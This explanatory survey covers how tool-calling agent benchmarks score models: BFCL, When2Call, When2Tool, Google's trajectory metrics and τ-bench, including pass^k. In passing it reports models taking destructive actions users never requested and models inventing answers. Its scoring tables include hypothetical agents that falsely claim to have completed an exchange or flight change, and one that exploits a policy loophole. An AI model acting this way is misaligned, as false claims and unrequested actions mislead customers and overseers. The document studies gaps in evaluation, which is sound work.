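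*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors of three fine-tuned models on 200 items that required several calls and a choice among tools. The models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 5.5%, 10% and 36% of the items. A model that made three of four necessary calls correctly would score zero on the item, the same as a model that made none.

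In BFCL's irrelevance category, none of the available tools fits the request, and the model passes by not calling any. One model failed on the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" by calling `lawsuit_search`, whose name only sounds related. The same three models wrongly called a tool on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 items.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that the irrelevance check tests only whether the model made a call. A model that explained it had no suitable tool would pass, but so would one that made up an answer, such as a Texas traffic law.

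### Conversations: state and responses

For conversations with several turns, BFCL does run the calls. It runs them on simulated versions of eight services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service, which have 128 functions in total. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the code of the March 2026 release and described how it scores a turn.

The program runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and every result that the reference calls returned also appears, in any order, among the results the model has received so far. The first condition is an end-state check, and the second tests whether the model obtained the information it needed.

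Agarwal and colleagues show a conversation in which a user asks an agent to add Omega Industries to a watchlist and later to buy 150 shares at the current price. For the purchase, the reference looks up the price, which is 457.23, and then places the order. The two conditions would treat different versions of this turn as follows:

| What the agent does | State | Responses | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
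| Looks up the price and places the order | Match | Match | Pass |
| Orders at an invented price of 557.23 | Differ | Incomplete | Fail |
| Guesses 457.23 without ever looking it up | Match | Incomplete | Fail |
| Looks up the price four times, then orders | Match | Match | Pass |
| Looks up the price, then asks for permission to order | Differ | Incomplete | Fail |

The fourth agent passes because BFCL doesn't penalize extra calls that leave the visible state unchanged. The fifth fails because it asks a question, and BFCL's scripted user never answers questions. Many owners of a trading account would prefer the agent that asked. In the basic conversations, 322 of the 734 reference turns delete something, send a message, spend money or take some other action that Kovalenko and Redchych classify as destructive, and none includes a request for confirmation first.

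To measure what BFCL does not check, they replayed the runs of 11 open models and counted destructive calls that the user had not requested. Penalizing these calls hardly changed the models' ranking (a correlation of 0.98), but it lowered the leading model's score by 14.5 points. Unnecessary steps accounted for 2% to 28% of the input tokens, depending on the model. The size of the penalty depends on which calls count as destructive. Four annotators, two of them language models, classified the functions, and a single vote was enough to label a function destructive.

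They then added a simulated user that replies when the agent asks before acting. This raised the scores of models that ask questions by up to four points, mostly because those models could now get missing details. Models still rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six while getting confirmation for every such call.

BFCL also has conversations in which a function or a necessary detail is missing, and the model should hold off on calling. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that two small models initially scored 0% and 11.7% on the conversations with missing functions. In any turn where the reference includes a call, a model that produces no readable call fails immediately, regardless of what else it writes.

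The multi-turn check also fails some runs that should pass. For *Forethought* (2026), three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failed runs across several benchmarks. In BFCL's multi-turn results, they found agents that had reached the required state in another valid way or had carried out a setup step missing from the reference. The paper gives no count of these corrections, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are. It also does not establish that the annotators were independent of the system under test.

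### Version 4: search, memory and format

Version 4 tests tasks closer to what agents do in practice. *bfcl guide*, a personal guide to the benchmark, describes two search tests. In one, search results include short extracts from the pages. The harder one leaves out the extracts, and the model has to decide whether to search again. The memory tests give the model one of three ways to store information: labelled entries, text it can search by meaning, or a running summary.

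The guide gives the weights used to calculate the overall score. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports results for a version of IBM's Granite model with about 3 billion parameters, and they fit these weights well. In the table, the agentic score is assumed to be the average of web search (1.00%) and memory (33.55%), and the irrelevance score is inferred from the other scores.

| Group | Weight | Granite's score | Points |
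|---|---|---|---|
| Original single-turn items | 10% | 87.04% | 8.7 |
| Live single-turn items | 10% | 76.54% | 7.7 |
| Irrelevance | 10% | About 76% | 7.6 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 23.00% | 6.9 |
| Agentic | 40% | 17.28% | 6.9 |
| Overall | | 37.76% | 37.8 |

The web search score is not a fair measure of Granite, because the tests need access to an outside search service. *TOUMAII* excludes them for that reason, but Granite's near-zero result still appears to count towards its overall score. If Granite had done as well on search as on memory, its total would be about 44%. According to PyPI, BFCL's summary scores also count any category a team did not run as zero, so overall scores from different papers are comparable only if the teams ran the same tests.

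The low weight on single-turn items makes sense, because some of them no longer separate models well. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested models from the top of the leaderboard in January 2025, and the five open models scored between 94.5% and 97.5% on the original requests. That 3-point spread is close to the 2.6 points that Agarwal and colleagues' corrections added to one model's score. Small models also do well on single-turn items. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the untrained starting model scores 94.5% on choosing among several tools and 92.5% on parallel calls, but only 21.9% on multi-turn conversations.

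Models score high partly because each item offers few tools. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added related tools, raising the average from 2.7 to 5.6 per item, all nine models lost between 1 and 7.5 points. In one case, a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, and the model requested the whole league table instead of using a tool that looks up one team. BFCL marks this wrong, although the table would contain the answer.

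The format sensitivity test does not count towards the overall score, according to the guide, but format can affect results considerably. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares 14 models on 309 BFCL items, once with calls in JSON, a common data format, and once with calls written as program code. The overall averages were close, at 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with code. But on parallel calls, the average fell from 85.5% with JSON to 71.4% with code, largely because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks incorrectly. On live items with several tools to choose from, the average was higher with code, at 83.0% compared with 73.1% for JSON. A low score can therefore reflect the required format as well as how well a model chooses its calls.

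### When2Call: call, ask or decline

Before it can choose the right arguments, an agent has to decide whether to call a tool at all. When2Call, the benchmark that Ross and colleagues built from BFCL's live items, distinguishes four responses:

- answer directly
- call a tool
- ask the user for more information
- say that it cannot answer with the tools it has

Every question requires a tool, for example because it concerns live data or a private database, so a model that answers directly is making the answer up. Ross and colleagues used a language model to turn each suitable BFCL item into up to three questions. One keeps the original request, so a tool call is correct. Another leaves out a required detail, so the model should ask for it. The third replaces the request with a related one that the tool cannot fulfil. For instance, a model with a tool for looking up student records might be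 asked about grades. These last questions are harder than typical irrelevance items, where the tools often have little to do with the request.

The test has 3,652 questions, each with four prepared answers, one for each type of response. For open models, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable as the model's choice, which requires no judge. Closed models do not provide these probabilities, so they write their own answers to 300 of the questions, and an LLM judge sorts each answer into one of the four types. The main score averages F1 across the four types, so a model that never responds that it cannot answer scores much lower.

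| Model | When2Call F1 | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8 | 36.5% |
| xLAM 7B | 31.5 | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.6 | 35.6% |

The two tests can give very different results. xLAM 7B, an open model specialised in tool use, usually avoids irrelevant tools but often picks the wrong alternative. GPT-4-Turbo does slightly better than GPT-4o on When2Call but far worse on irrelevance. Some open models also chose to call a tool when they had none, from 9% of the time for the largest xLAM model to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

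Training a model to be more cautious can make it miss calls that it should make. When Ross and colleagues added their examples to the ordinary fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model, its When2Call score rose from 29.7 to 48.1, but its accuracy on BFCL's live calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses worked better, scoring 51.0 on When2Call and 54.0% on the live calls. An evaluation therefore needs both items that require a call and items that don't, because a model that never called a tool would get a perfect score on irrelevance alone.

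The questions are synthetic, and Ross and colleagues estimate from a sample that 92% of them are good quality. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same four choices as training labels for individual turns in longer runs.

### When2Tool: calls the agent did not need

When2Call cannot detect unnecessary calls, because a direct answer is never right on its tasks. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for them with a benchmark named When2Tool. Its 2,700 test tasks, set in 18 simulated environments, cover calculation, factual knowledge and multi-step procedures. Each environment has easy, medium and hard versions. An easy factual question might be about the capital of France, which most models know, and a hard one about an invented place, which the model has to look up.

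The six open models in the test called tools far too often. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The names and arguments in these calls could still be correct, so a syntax-tree check would pass many of them if the reference contained the same calls.

Telling a model that tools are expensive reduced the number of calls, but it also discouraged necessary ones. Sun and colleagues measure this as the accuracy lost for each call saved:

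cost per saved call = fall in accuracy ÷ fall in calls per task

On medium tasks, Qwen3-4B made 0.86 fewer calls per task and its accuracy fell by 20.7 percentage points, a drop of about 24 points for each call removed. The drop per call was 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped in some cases, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It described calls without producing valid ones.

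Sun and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to respond, and trained a simple classifier on it to predict whether the model would fail the task without a tool. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore contained this information even when they made a poor choice about whether to use a tool.

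Based on this prediction, they began the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average across the six models. The sentence only partly worked on the Llama models, and controlling them reliably required forcing the response into the format of a direct answer or a tool call.

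## Google's trajectory metrics: comparing the agent's steps with an expected path

Like BFCL's single-turn check, Google's trajectory metrics compare an agent's calls with a reference, but they cover the whole sequence of calls in a run, which Google calls a trajectory. *Introducing agent evaluation in Vertex AI Gen AI evaluation service* (Sigler and Nardini, 2025) announced six of these metrics in January 2025 for Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications.

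Most of the metrics require a developer to write a reference path, the list of calls the agent should make for a given request. Code then compares that list with the calls the agent made.

### The six metrics

Google Cloud's current documentation, *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, still defines the same six metrics. In the table, E is the expected path, with m calls, and P is the path the agent took, with n calls.

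| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if P and E contain the same calls in the same order, otherwise 0 |
| In-order match | 1 if P contains every call in E in the same order, with or without extra calls, otherwise 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 if P contains every call in E in any order, with or without extra calls, otherwise 0 |
| Precision | Number of calls in P that also appear in E ÷ n |
| Recall | Number of calls in E that also appear in P ÷ m |
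| Single-tool use | 1 if P contains a tool that the developer names, otherwise 0 |

Of Google's trajectory metrics, only single-tool use works without a reference path. Foundry's task navigation efficiency also compares the agent's steps with a reference path, but it includes F1, which Google's list does not.

Suppose a developer expects a travel agent to look up the customer's details (A), search for flights (B) and book one (C). The agent also has a tool that returns baggage rules (X) and another that finds and books a flight in one step (D). The metrics would score five possible runs as follows:

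| Path taken | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, X, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

In the second run, three of the agent's four calls are on the expected path, so precision is 3/4. The agent made all three expected calls, so recall is 3/3, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86.

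The main weakness of these metrics is that a failed run can score higher than a successful one, as the last two runs show. The agent that took the path A, D booked the flight, but its run fails every matching mode and has an F1 of 0.40. The agent that stopped after A, B left the customer without a ticket, yet its F1 is twice as high. Checking for the booking tool C with single-tool use would not distinguish the two runs, because neither contains it.

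The scores also don't depend on what an extra call does. If X cancelled one of the customer's other flights, the second run would still pass both looser modes and have a precision of 0.75.

### What counts as the same call

An agent can call the expected tool with different arguments, as it does in two home assistant cases in Google Cloud's sample data. In one, the agent turns off `device_3` instead of the expected `device_2`. In the other, it reads the wrong user's preferences and then sets the living room to the expected 23 degrees.

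Google Cloud's exact match metric requires identical calls, so both runs fail. If precision and recall also compare arguments, they are 0 for the first run and 0.5 for the second. Comparing only tool names would give both runs full marks, even though one agent switched off the wrong device.

Foundry can compare tool names alone or tool names with parameters. For the second option, Microsoft lists one set of parameters under each tool name, so there is no obvious way to specify that an agent should call the same tool twice with different values, such as to search for an outbound flight and then a return flight.

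LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four matching modes. By default, they treat two calls as equal only if both the tool and the arguments match, according to LangChain's *Agent Evals*:

- Strict mode requires the same calls in the same order, and the same structure of messages around them.
- Unordered mode accepts the same calls in any order, but no extra ones.
- Superset mode allows extra calls, like Google's any-order match.
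- Subset mode passes an agent that calls nothing outside the reference.

Subset mode would catch the extra call X, which Google's two looser modes allow, but it would also pass the run that stopped before booking. A developer who wants to catch both errors without requiring a particular order could use unordered mode.

Repeated calls cause another discrepancy. Under Google Cloud's written formula, the path A, B, B, B, C has a precision of 1, because every call in it also appears in the expected path. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents an evaluation toolkit, matches each call with at most one expected call. Two of the three B calls would then be unmatched, reducing precision to 3/5.

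### Google's later versions

Google also includes path matching in its Agent Development Kit, a library for building and testing agents. Google's *Evaluation Criteria* describes how the kit combines the three matching modes into one criterion. The kit gives each turn of a conversation a 1 if the agent's calls match the expected ones and a 0 if they don't, then averages the results, so an agent that matches in three turns out of four scores 0.75. The developer sets the score needed to pass. Exact match is the default, and in October 2025 it was the only mode Google documented for this criterion.

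Google recommends the criterion for regression testing, which checks whether a change to an agent has altered its behaviour on established cases. Exact match suits procedures that allow no deviation, while any-order match suits tasks such as running five searches whose order doesn't matter. The kit also reports how many tool calls the agent made, but doesn't grade the number as a pass or fail. Developers can use it to spot a rise in calls without writing an expected path.

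The evaluation service became generally available in July 2026, on what is now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* mostly covers LLM judges, including ones for trajectory quality and tool use, and does not mention any of the original path-matching metrics. For each test case, a model writes pass-or-fail criteria based on the case, the developer's instructions and the tool definitions, then grades the trace against them. This method doesn't need an expected path, but the result depends on how well the model writes and applies the criteria.

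### Most tasks have several valid paths

A reference path records one way to do a task. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark that gives a single path for each request and found other valid paths. They argue that comparing agents with one path makes the assessment less accurate, but that writing out every valid path would be too expensive. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that matching against one path penalizes legitimate exploration.

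*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) gives some idea of how often tools are interchangeable. Its tasks contain 4,651 points at which the agent must achieve some effect with a tool. Two or more tools would work at 15.5% of these points, and as many as twelve would work at some. If the points were independent, a task with five of them would have about a 57% chance of including at least one where more than one tool would work. These figures count only substitute tools, not differences in the order of steps.

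Path metrics can also make a failing agent look good. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on geographic analysis and compares their output with an exact answer. The agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. Models that performed more of the operations also solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.99, so closeness to the path was a good guide to which model was better but overstated how often it succeeded. The benchmark uses this measure only for diagnosis. According to the paper, a formal path metric would need a definition of when two paths are equivalent.

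### How much an agent's path varies

Even a single agent may take different paths when it repeats a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, producing 1,140 traces. The tasks included emailing a contact, finding a free slot in a calendar and calculating the value of an inventory. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs began with the model.

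To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted how many tool names it would take to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer sequence

The paths A, B, C and A, X, B, C differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The average similarity across all pairs of runs was 0.87. Most models produced, on average, 1.6 to 2.2 different sequences per task in ten runs, while Llama 3.3 70B produced 3.3.

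Arguments varied more. Yagubyan measured their consistency as the share of argument values that two runs had in common at the same step. This share averaged 0.69 but fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?" The final replies were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time.

These results are a problem for exact matching in regression tests. A developer might record one good run, change nothing, and see the next run fail because the agent phrased a search differently. Yagubyan suggests testing tool names and patterns in the arguments instead of the wording of the reply. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases, so he also proposes comparing only those steps with a reference while an agent is in use.

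Consistency was associated with correctness. Yagubyan grouped the runs by model and task. In groups with a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in groups with lower similarity. But the correlation was only 0.32, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in correctness. Consistency in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness.

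The link also comes partly from how Yagubyan defined a correct run. The agent had to call all the tools listed for the task, use suitable values for the key arguments and give a reply that matched an expected pattern. An agent that sometimes skipped a listed tool would therefore lose points for both consistency and correctness, even if its path was valid. The scoring did allow alternatives on at least one vague task. Difficult or vague tasks could also lower both scores independently. Yagubyan acknowledges that the scoring does not fully assess meaning and recommends having people grade a sample.

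The study therefore gives only weak support for using consistency to predict success. It used one temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, and each category had only three or four tasks. A high score also means only that an agent repeats itself, so an agent that always stopped after A, B would be perfectly consistent.

### Allowing for other paths

One response to the objection is to loosen the match. In-order and any-order matching both allow extra steps, and any-order matching also allows a different sequence. Neither accepts a substitute tool, so both still fail the run that booked the flight with D. Any-order matching can also hide a serious error, because it would pass a run that issued a refund before checking eligibility.

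A developer can instead list several acceptable paths. *AuditKIT* calculates all of a run's scores against the listed path that fits it best, but someone still has to think of the alternatives. *DynamicMCPBench* reduces this work by listing interchangeable tools for each required effect and specifying order only where it matters. If a task has three steps and two suitable tools for each, the developer lists six tools instead of eight complete paths. An optional LLM judge can accept an equivalent tool that the list omits, but it cannot overturn a pass.

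Another response is to give an LLM judge the expected path as an example. In *CIPO*, a paper on training agents to use tools, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) give the judge the request, a reference path, the agent's calls and the agent's final answer. They tell the judge to treat the reference as "only one possible solution path" and to accept tools that do the same job. A judge that follows these instructions should pass the run that used D.

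This flexibility can make the scoring too lenient. On 100 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, the judge gave the agents trained with CIPO an average success rate of about 36%, but the rate was about 25% when Li and colleagues checked whether the environment had ended in the required state. Mistakes by the judge explain at most part of the difference, because the judge's figure counts partial completion as success and its instructions exclude tool errors from the assessment. But a team that reported only the judge's figure would greatly overstate how many tasks its agent had finished.

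Some judges need no reference path at all. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) measures exact matches and the inclusion of required tools where it has an expected path, and uses a judge where it does not. Kim and colleagues' method, TRACE, stores each call and its result in an "evidence bank". After the agent has answered correctly, a judge picks out the smallest set of entries needed to support the answer:

efficiency = number of necessary entries ÷ total number of entries

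If the judge marked the baggage rules as unnecessary, A, X, B, C would score 0.75, the same as its precision under Google's formula. The path A, D would score 1 if both its steps were necessary. The judge might wrongly mark a step as unnecessary when only a rule requires it, such as an identity check, because the final answer doesn't depend on it.

Kim and colleagues tested TRACE by inserting unnecessary steps into valid paths. On one dataset, GPT-4.1 labelled the steps correctly 94.2% of the time with TRACE and 81.5% of the time when it judged the whole trace directly. On a second dataset, the improvement was under two points for the four larger models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with TRACE. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved on both datasets but reached only 70.5% and 64.1%.

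### Checking whether each step could run

As a third response, *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each call could run when the agent made it, instead of comparing paths. The tool has to be available, the arguments have to fit its definition, any values taken from earlier steps have to exist, and the environment has to be in a suitable state. For example, an agent cannot cancel a reservation it has not yet made. Code makes these checks by replaying the calls.

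A prefix is the part of a run from the first call up to some later one, and it is executable if every call in it could run. The main measures are:

- First-error depth: the position of the first call that could not run, or one more than the number of calls if all could.
- Trajectory executability rate: the share of runs in which every call could run.
- Average executable share: (first-error depth − 1) ÷ number of calls, averaged over all runs.
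- Recovery rate: the share of runs with an invalid call that still succeeded.

If an agent makes five calls and the first that cannot run is the third, the first-error depth is 3 and the executable share is (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. The path A, D would get full marks if both calls could run, regardless of which path the developer expected.

Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to 6,768 runs from three benchmarks, including BFCL's multi-turn conversations. In one BFCL test, Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan. Every call was executable in only 10 of 200 conversations, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 succeeded after recovering from at least one invalid call. These made up 93% of the successes, and the overall success rate was 74%. When a language model checked the plan first, the share of fully executable runs rose from 5% to 88%, but the success rate rose only to 79%.

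Measuring only success would have missed most of that improvement. How much the improvement matters depends on the kind of invalid call. If a tool rejects an attempt to delete a contact because the agent lacks the contact's identifier, the agent can easily look it up and try again. Checking plans also produced no statistically significant changes in executability in a separate experiment on airline and retail customer service.

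A call can run without being the right one. The original flight trace could receive a perfect executability score because its only call ran without an error, and the path A, B would have the same problem. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore recommend reporting executability together with final success. The method also requires explicit rules for when each call is valid and access to the environment's state. That access may be hard to get when an agent works through ordinary web pages.

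## τ-bench: checking what the agent changed in a database

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents that scores a run mainly by what the agent has changed in a database. The path doesn't affect the score, so a travel agent that found and booked a flight in one step would do as well as one that took three. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it to test two abilities that existing benchmarks left out: dealing with human users and following a business's rules.

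Each task takes place in a simulated online shop or airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Some of the agent's tools only read these records, while others change them. A policy document sets out what the agent may do. For example, before changing an order, the shop's agent must verify who the customer is, describe the change and get an explicit yes.

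A language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, give the customer's identity, request and preferences, and it reveals these details as the conversation goes on. Its wording varies, so two runs of the same task can unfold differently.

### One task to carry out and one to refuse

In one retail task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order, a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he will accept one without a backlight. The reference consists of the tool calls that a correct agent would make. Only one changes the database, an exchange call that specifies the order, the two old items, the two new ones and a payment method.

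The program scores the run as follows:

1. It gives the agent a fresh copy of the database.
2. The agent talks to the simulated customer and calls tools, some of which may change that copy.
3. When the conversation ends, the program takes a second fresh copy and runs the reference calls on it.
4. It compares the two copies. If any record differs, the run scores 0.
5. If the task lists facts that the customer needed to hear, such as a price, the program searches the agent's messages for them. If one is missing, the run scores 0.

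The result is a product of two terms, each either 0 or 1, so a run has to pass both parts:

score = database match × required information given

The comparison works only if each task has a single correct end state, so the task includes Yusuf's second choice of keyboard. Without it, one agent might choose a keyboard with no backlight and another a smaller one, and both choices would be defensible.

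As an example of a request the agent should refuse, Yao and colleagues describe an airline customer who wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. Suppose the customer also can't cancel under the policy, because the booking is more than a day old and uninsured. The agent should then change nothing, so the reference contains no calls that alter the database, and the database should end as it started. The airline's tools would make the forbidden change if the agent requested it, so the policy requires the agent to check the rules before making the call.

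| Task | What the agent does | Database | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Exchanges both items for the right ones | Match | 1 |
| Exchange | Reads another customer's order, then makes the right exchange | Match | 1 |
| Exchange | Makes the right exchange without asking the customer to confirm | Match | 1 |
| Exchange | Claims to have exchanged both items, but makes no exchange | Differ | 0 |
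| Refusal | Explains the rule and changes nothing | Match | 1 |
| Refusal | Changes the flight | Differ | 0 |
| Refusal | Sends an irrelevant reply and does nothing else | Match | 1 |
| Refusal | Claims to have changed the flight, but changes nothing | Match | 1 |

The last row assumes that the task lists no required information. A customer who believed the false claim would turn up for the wrong flight, but the check compares only database records, so the same claim fails on the exchange task and passes on the refusal task.

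### What a matching database proves

A match between the final database and the expected one shows that the agent's calls had the right combined effect on the records. None of Foundry's nine evaluators shows this. Comparing the databases would reveal a reservation that a booking tool confirmed but never saved.

The final database can match even if the agent broke the rules, as with the refunds in Mohammadi's support desk that skipped the eligibility check. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. Procedure-Aware Evaluation also checks the agent's steps, to find runs that succeed while breaking the rules. If an agent changed a customer's address and then changed it back, the final database would not show the mistake. The check also does not cover anything outside the database, such as a promise that the parcel will arrive tomorrow.

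The comparison can also fail a good run. In Anthropic's example, a task from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, the reference outcome was for the agent to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 instead found a loophole. It upgraded the ticket to a different cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight. The run failed because the database no longer matched the reference.

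### pass@k and pass^k

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, τ-bench repeats each task. There are two common ways to summarize the results, and their names are easy to confuse:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k runs succeed.

The pass@k metric comes from code generation, where a programmer can produce several solutions, test them and keep one that works. A customer gets only one conversation, so pass^k suits a service agent better.

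Suppose that an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimators are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Only two runs failed, so every set of four includes at least one success and pass@4 is 100%.

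| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 96% | 54% |
| 3 | 100% | 36% |
| 4 | 100% | 21% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

A simpler estimate of pass^4 would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. This would be correct if the agent's true success rate were 75%, but that rate is itself an estimate from eight runs, and raising an estimated rate to a power gives an answer that is too high on average. For example, if an agent's true success rate is 50%, its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 25%. In two runs, it will score 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time. Squaring those scores and averaging them, weighted by how often they occur, gives 37.5%. The formula for pass^2 gives 100%, 0% and 0% in the same three cases, which averages to the correct 25%.

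The program calculates each measure for every task, then averages the results across tasks. Pass^4 can therefore distinguish between agents with the same success rate. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has a success rate and a pass^4 of 50%. An agent with an even chance of passing each task also has a success rate of 50%, but its pass^4 is about 6%. The first agent's developer can withdraw it from the tasks it fails, whereas the second agent is unreliable on every task.

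*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes pass^k in passing as "the fraction of k independent runs that succeed". That phrase fits the ordinary success rate, which would be 75% in the example above. A team that computed pass^k this way would greatly overstate its agent's reliability.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o had the highest average success rate, at 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and weak on others. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

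### τ²-bench: the user gets tools too

In the original benchmark, only the agent can change the database. The simulated customer supplies information and answers questions. This suits refunds and reservations, but in technical support the customer often has to make changes too, following the technician's instructions.

Barres and colleagues therefore added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has a simulated phone. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, 6 of which change them. The user has 30 tools for the phone, 15 of which change its settings. The agent cannot see the phone, so it has to ask the user to check the status bar or switch off airplane mode. Some repairs need both the agent and the user. For instance, the agent might have to enable roaming on the account before the phone can connect abroad.

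They also changed how tasks are built and scored. Each fault consists of three sets of functions:

- Initialization functions create the problem, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions fix it, here by turning airplane mode off.
- Assertion functions test whether the fix worked, for example by checking that the phone's service status is "connected".

A generator combines faults from 15 groups, taking at most one from each, and can produce 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. For every task, the generator checks that the solution satisfies all the assertions, which rules out impossible tasks. It also checks that the problem persists until every part of the solution is in place, so an agent that does nothing will fail, whereas it would pass the airline refusal task.

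Telecom tasks use only the assertions to decide success, so an agent can pass by restoring the service in any way. However, the program checks only the conditions someone thought to include. If the agent restored the connection but also suspended another of the customer's lines, an assertion about the connection would still hold, but comparing the whole database would reveal the suspension. For other tasks, developers can combine assertions with the original database comparison, a search for required information, a list of required actions, or statements about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause.

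Giving the simulated user a phone also made the simulation more reliable. The user made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail, and critical errors in 6%, compared with 12%. These errors can lower an agent's score even when the agent makes no mistakes. If critical errors occurred at random and each caused a failure, a perfect retail agent would have a pass^4 of only about 60%.

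In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 49% of telecom runs, o4-mini on 42% and GPT-4.1 on 34%. When Barres and colleagues had the agent control every tool itself, success rates were about 20 points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding another person rather than working out the repair. All three models are well over a year old, so their scores are no guide to what current agents can do.

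### τ³-bench: documents and voice

Barres dates the release of τ³-bench to March 18, 2026. Harbor's catalogue entry for running the benchmark, *sierra-research/tau3-bench*, lists 375 tasks in four domains: retail, airline, telecom and banking.

The rules for the new domain, banking, are spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all, which Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, wrote to resemble a bank's internal knowledge base. Some give product details such as interest rates and fees, and others give staff procedures for disputes, replacement cards and identity checks. A task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. A failed end-state check is harder to interpret than in retail because the agent may have missed a relevant document or misapplied a rule it found, and a developer has to read the trace to tell which.

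*τ-Voice* extends the tests to agents that listen and speak at the same time. The simulated customer speaks in realistic, controllable audio, and the agent has to complete the same kind of checkable task, so researchers can compare the voice and text versions of an agent directly. According to Barres, voice agents closed most of the gap with text models that don't use extended reasoning in about eight months.

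### Errors in the tasks

An end-state check is only as good as its reference, and some of τ-bench's references were wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a university leaderboard for agents, describes several kinds of error in the airline tasks:

- The reference breaks the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the agent may not cancel, or by issuing a travel certificate to a customer who does not meet the conditions.
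- The request is ambiguous or leaves out necessary details.
- The task refers to dates in the past, so the agent cannot do what the customer asks.

If a task's reference breaks the policy, an agent that correctly refuses to cancel a flight fails, and one that breaks the rule passes. If a task is ambiguous, an agent may choose a sensible interpretation and still end in the wrong state. With only 50 airline tasks, each one is worth two percentage points. If five had unusable references, a perfect agent could score no more than 90%, and repeating the runs would not raise that limit. The errors would also lower pass^k, since an agent that always follows the policy would fail every run of a task whose reference breaks it.

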